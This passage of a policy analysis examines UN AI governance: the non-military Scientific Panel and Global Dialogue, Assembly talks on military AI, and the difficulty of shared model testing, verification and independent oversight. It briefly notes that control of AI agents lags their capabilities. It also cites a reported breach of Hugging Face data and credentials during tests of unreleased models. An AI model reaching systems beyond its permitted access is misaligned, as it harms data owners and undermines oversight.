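In his speech to the Council on 24 November, Guterres also asked states to build "effective cooperation" through two new UN bodies, Xinhua reported. One is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all countries, and the other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of experts. The General Assembly confined both to non-military AI, so neither can investigate a suspicious drone strike or write rules for weapons. The Assembly discusses military AI in separate informal meetings.

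### What the Assembly created

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the founding resolution of 26 August, gives the Panel 40 members, who serve three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose interests that could affect their impartiality.

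The Panel produces one report a year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, based on existing research. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts could write that a common safety test misses dangerous behaviour, but not that governments should require a better one. The resolution gives them no right to demand data from companies or armies.

The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and includes companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments. It discusses subjects such as safe AI, human rights, human oversight and the gap between rich and poor countries. Its two co-chairs then write a non-binding summary.

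The co-chairs of the next meeting, in New York in May 2027, will hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology that UN members adopted in 2024. The review will take place during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when states may also decide whether to continue both bodies. The resolution calls the Dialogue annual but schedules only the 2026 and 2027 meetings.

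### Non-military only

The resolution says that the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue "are limited to the non-military domain". Diplomats tightened this clause during drafting. An early version, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), used "non-military" only to describe the Global Digital Compact. The next draft applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the draft of 17 July extended it to everything the two bodies do. The clause is in the preamble, which usually gives background rather than instructions, but it is explicit enough for any government to cite it in objecting if the Panel studied targeting software.

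Opening the first Dialogue in July, Guterres said that it was about civilian AI, "but AI does not respect that line", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He then spoke about killer robots. A guest can go beyond civilian AI in a speech more easily than the Panel can in a report.

The two bodies can still help indirectly, because civilian and military AI share many weaknesses. Automation bias, for example, affects radiologists as well as targeting officers. The Panel could review the medical research on how to prevent it, and a defence ministry could use the findings. Better tests for a civilian language model would also help an army that uses the same model to summarise intelligence. But the Panel can't study how often Maven mislabels a school, and the Dialogue can't discuss how long a drone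 should be allowed to search a farming district.

### Where the Assembly discusses military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the Assembly's work on military AI with a resolution in 2024. In the First Committee, 165 states supported it and only North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In December 2025 the full Assembly adopted a second resolution by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions. Burundi, Israel and the United States joined North Korea and Russia in voting against it, the United Nations reported. The United States had voted for the 2024 text, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

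The second resolution set up "informal exchanges", which were held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls them the first such gathering under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. Experts described Maven and software that recommends courses of action to commanders, so the exchanges covered the decision-support systems that a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out.

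Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia adamantly opposed anything binding, Klare writes, and participants agreed only that more talks would be useful. The resolution asked only for a factual summary, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was to give the First Committee in the autumn. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, wanted states to use the months before then to work out what the Assembly should do next. It is unclear whether the Assembly has agreed on a next step.

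*AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, suggests that the exchanges could grow into a permanent forum for all states, but warns that the great powers are reluctant to make rules together. A forum without the United States could still help smaller armies decide what to ask of the companies that sell them targeting software, but its members would learn little about how Maven works.

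### The first report and the first Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July, a few days before the Dialogue met in Geneva. The Panel's chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who briefed the Council on AI in 2025, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Panel found that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) list some of the findings in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing. The length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per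 cent.

The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought that doing so would politicise the evidence. According to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, they wanted the report to be a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that don't develop AI. A foreign ministry with two people working on AI can now cite the same findings as the US or Chinese government, but it has to decide for itself how to respond to them.

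The Dialogue followed on 6 and 7 July. Guterres spoke of 193 nations taking part, but the co-chairs' summary reports delegations from 163 countries, along with more than 60 ministers and 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The summary, the meeting's main formal product, records calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, and for protecting human rights and children.

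The consultations beforehand, which may have been more revealing, drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first. Most other groups ranked safety first. For many governments, the pressing problem is that they have no AI industry to regulate. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026).

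Guterres offered a UN network for sharing AI skills, for which more than 20 states had nominated centres, and promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a global fund. He said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and that public investment in developing countries' AI capacity was "a rounding error" by comparison.

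### How governments treat the two bodies

When the Assembly approved the Panel's 40 members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against, AP (2026) reported. The United States still sent a White House science adviser, Katie Strickland, to the Dialogue, where she talked about AI adoption and economic growth. Washington has put more effort into Pax Silica, its own initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The initiative had 24 signatories after a summit in June.

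China has long wanted the UN to lead on AI governance. In 2024 Fu Cong called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", as quoted in Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. China is also setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion that month in which speakers said the new organisation was more for show than a source of clear commitments. No Western country and few African ones had joined.

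The European Union supports both UN bodies. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), calls the first Dialogue a milestone, and the EU's speaker in Geneva stressed the need for independent science. The EU also joined Pax Silica, an American initiative, in June.

A vote in November showed that support for the two bodies can easily get caught up in other disputes. Russia introduced a draft resolution that affirmed the UN's role in discussing non-military AI for development and expressed support for the Panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42 abstentions and lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua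 as co-sponsors. The Russian newspaper published the result before midnight New York time on 24 November, so the committee apparently voted on the day Guterres spoke. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

The 57 states that voted against the draft opposed its text or handling, not the Panel or the Dialogue. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that Russia was trying to influence the review of UN digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada's objections were mainly procedural, while the United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the next Dialogue. The founding resolution relies on voluntary contributions for their travel.

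Russia's draft also left out military AI. A government can therefore promote the UN as the place to discuss AI while opposing binding rules on its use in war, as Russia did in June.

### Common baselines for frontier AI

Guterres asked the Council for common baselines for frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models. A baseline might require every developer to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to withhold it if the safeguards failed. He has not said which tests or limits he wants.

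California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of the most powerful models, but the EU has postponed the act's separate rules for high-risk uses by 16 months. The act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

In June 2026, the US government issued an order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing, though the government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials use a classified process to decide which models the scheme covers, so other countries can't simply adopt the same threshold. No baseline applies in both the United States and China.

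### Shared ways to measure and verify risk

Without common methods, two governments can test the same model and report very different risks. If a model succeeds at a dangerous hacking task in 5 per cent of attempts, a laboratory that gives it one attempt will usually see it fail. A laboratory that allows 20 independent attempts has a 64 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Both results are correct, but a minister who reads only one could draw the wrong conclusion.

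The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In July a Chinese research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their tests. There is also an older scientific review, which Bengio chairs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarises the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts. Its advisers were nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU.

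Agreeing on a test is much harder than agreeing on a summary of research. Verification is harder still, because an outsider has to confirm that the company properly tested the model it actually released, which requires access to the model and to the company's records. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise wanted independent evaluators in addition to the government institutes. They also complained that outsiders see little of how laboratories manage risks internally, apart from the documents the companies choose to publish.

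### A framework with independent oversight

Guterres wants states to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by "credible and independent oversight". The Panel is meant to be independent, but it has no oversight role. The G7, a group of rich democracies, has a reporting framework for AI developers called the Hiroshima AI Process. Officials updated it in May, but the G7 leaders didn't mention it in the texts they adopted in June.

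Proper oversight would need inspectors, or at least a right to demand answers. The International Atomic Energy Agency can check nuclear material because states have signed agreements that let its inspectors in. By the Panel's figures, an AI agency without the United States and China would have no access to about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and neither government has offered such access.

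### Holding companies to account

The rules in California and the EU give authorities some power over AI companies, but only within their own jurisdictions. Incidents can involve several companies; in the July discussion, one participant cited a recent breach of Hugging Face's internal data and credentials by OpenAI researchers who were testing unreleased models. A company in another country that had stored data with Hugging Face would want to know what happened, but no international system requires anyone to tell it.

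Guterres made his most specific proposal, an AI Child Safety Pledge, in July. Companies that signed would agree not to release a system that children can use unless it has undergone child-specific tests and independent oversight. The pledge is voluntary, so a company that refuses to sign faces no penalty under it.

A US presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. A company that expects to be held responsible for wrongful strikes has good reason to limit how armies use its models, but under this policy it could lose its contract for doing so.

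### All countries or the few that build it

The best argument for universal bodies is that AI affects people everywhere, while a few companies and governments make most of the decisions. If someone uses an American or Chinese model to attack a Kenyan bank, Kenya's regulators need evidence and foreign contacts to respond. Countries without AI laboratories also buy AI, host data centres and pass laws, so companies would have to take notice if these countries agreed on what to require. Interest has grown. In September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI in the Assembly's general debate, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

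But 128 speeches can't force a laboratory in California or Hangzhou to delay a dangerous model, while the United States and China could each do so at home. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the Assembly would achieve much unless those two countries cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to misuse of a model that anyone can download. One speaker thought the UN could at best coordinate existing institutions.

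For frontier AI, this second view is more convincing. An agreement between the United States and China on one test and one way of reporting accidents would probably reduce the danger more than another universal declaration. Other countries would have reason to worry, since the two countries could also use the deal to protect their lead. The Panel could help by telling the others whether the test was any good.

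Unlike a frontier model, a drone that recognises trucks doesn't need an enormous data centre, so the United States and China could not control the spread of such drones by themselves, even if they agreed to try. A forum for all states is therefore more valuable for weapons than for frontier AI. But the Dialogue is not allowed to discuss weapons, and the United States stayed away from the June exchanges, where weapons could be discussed.
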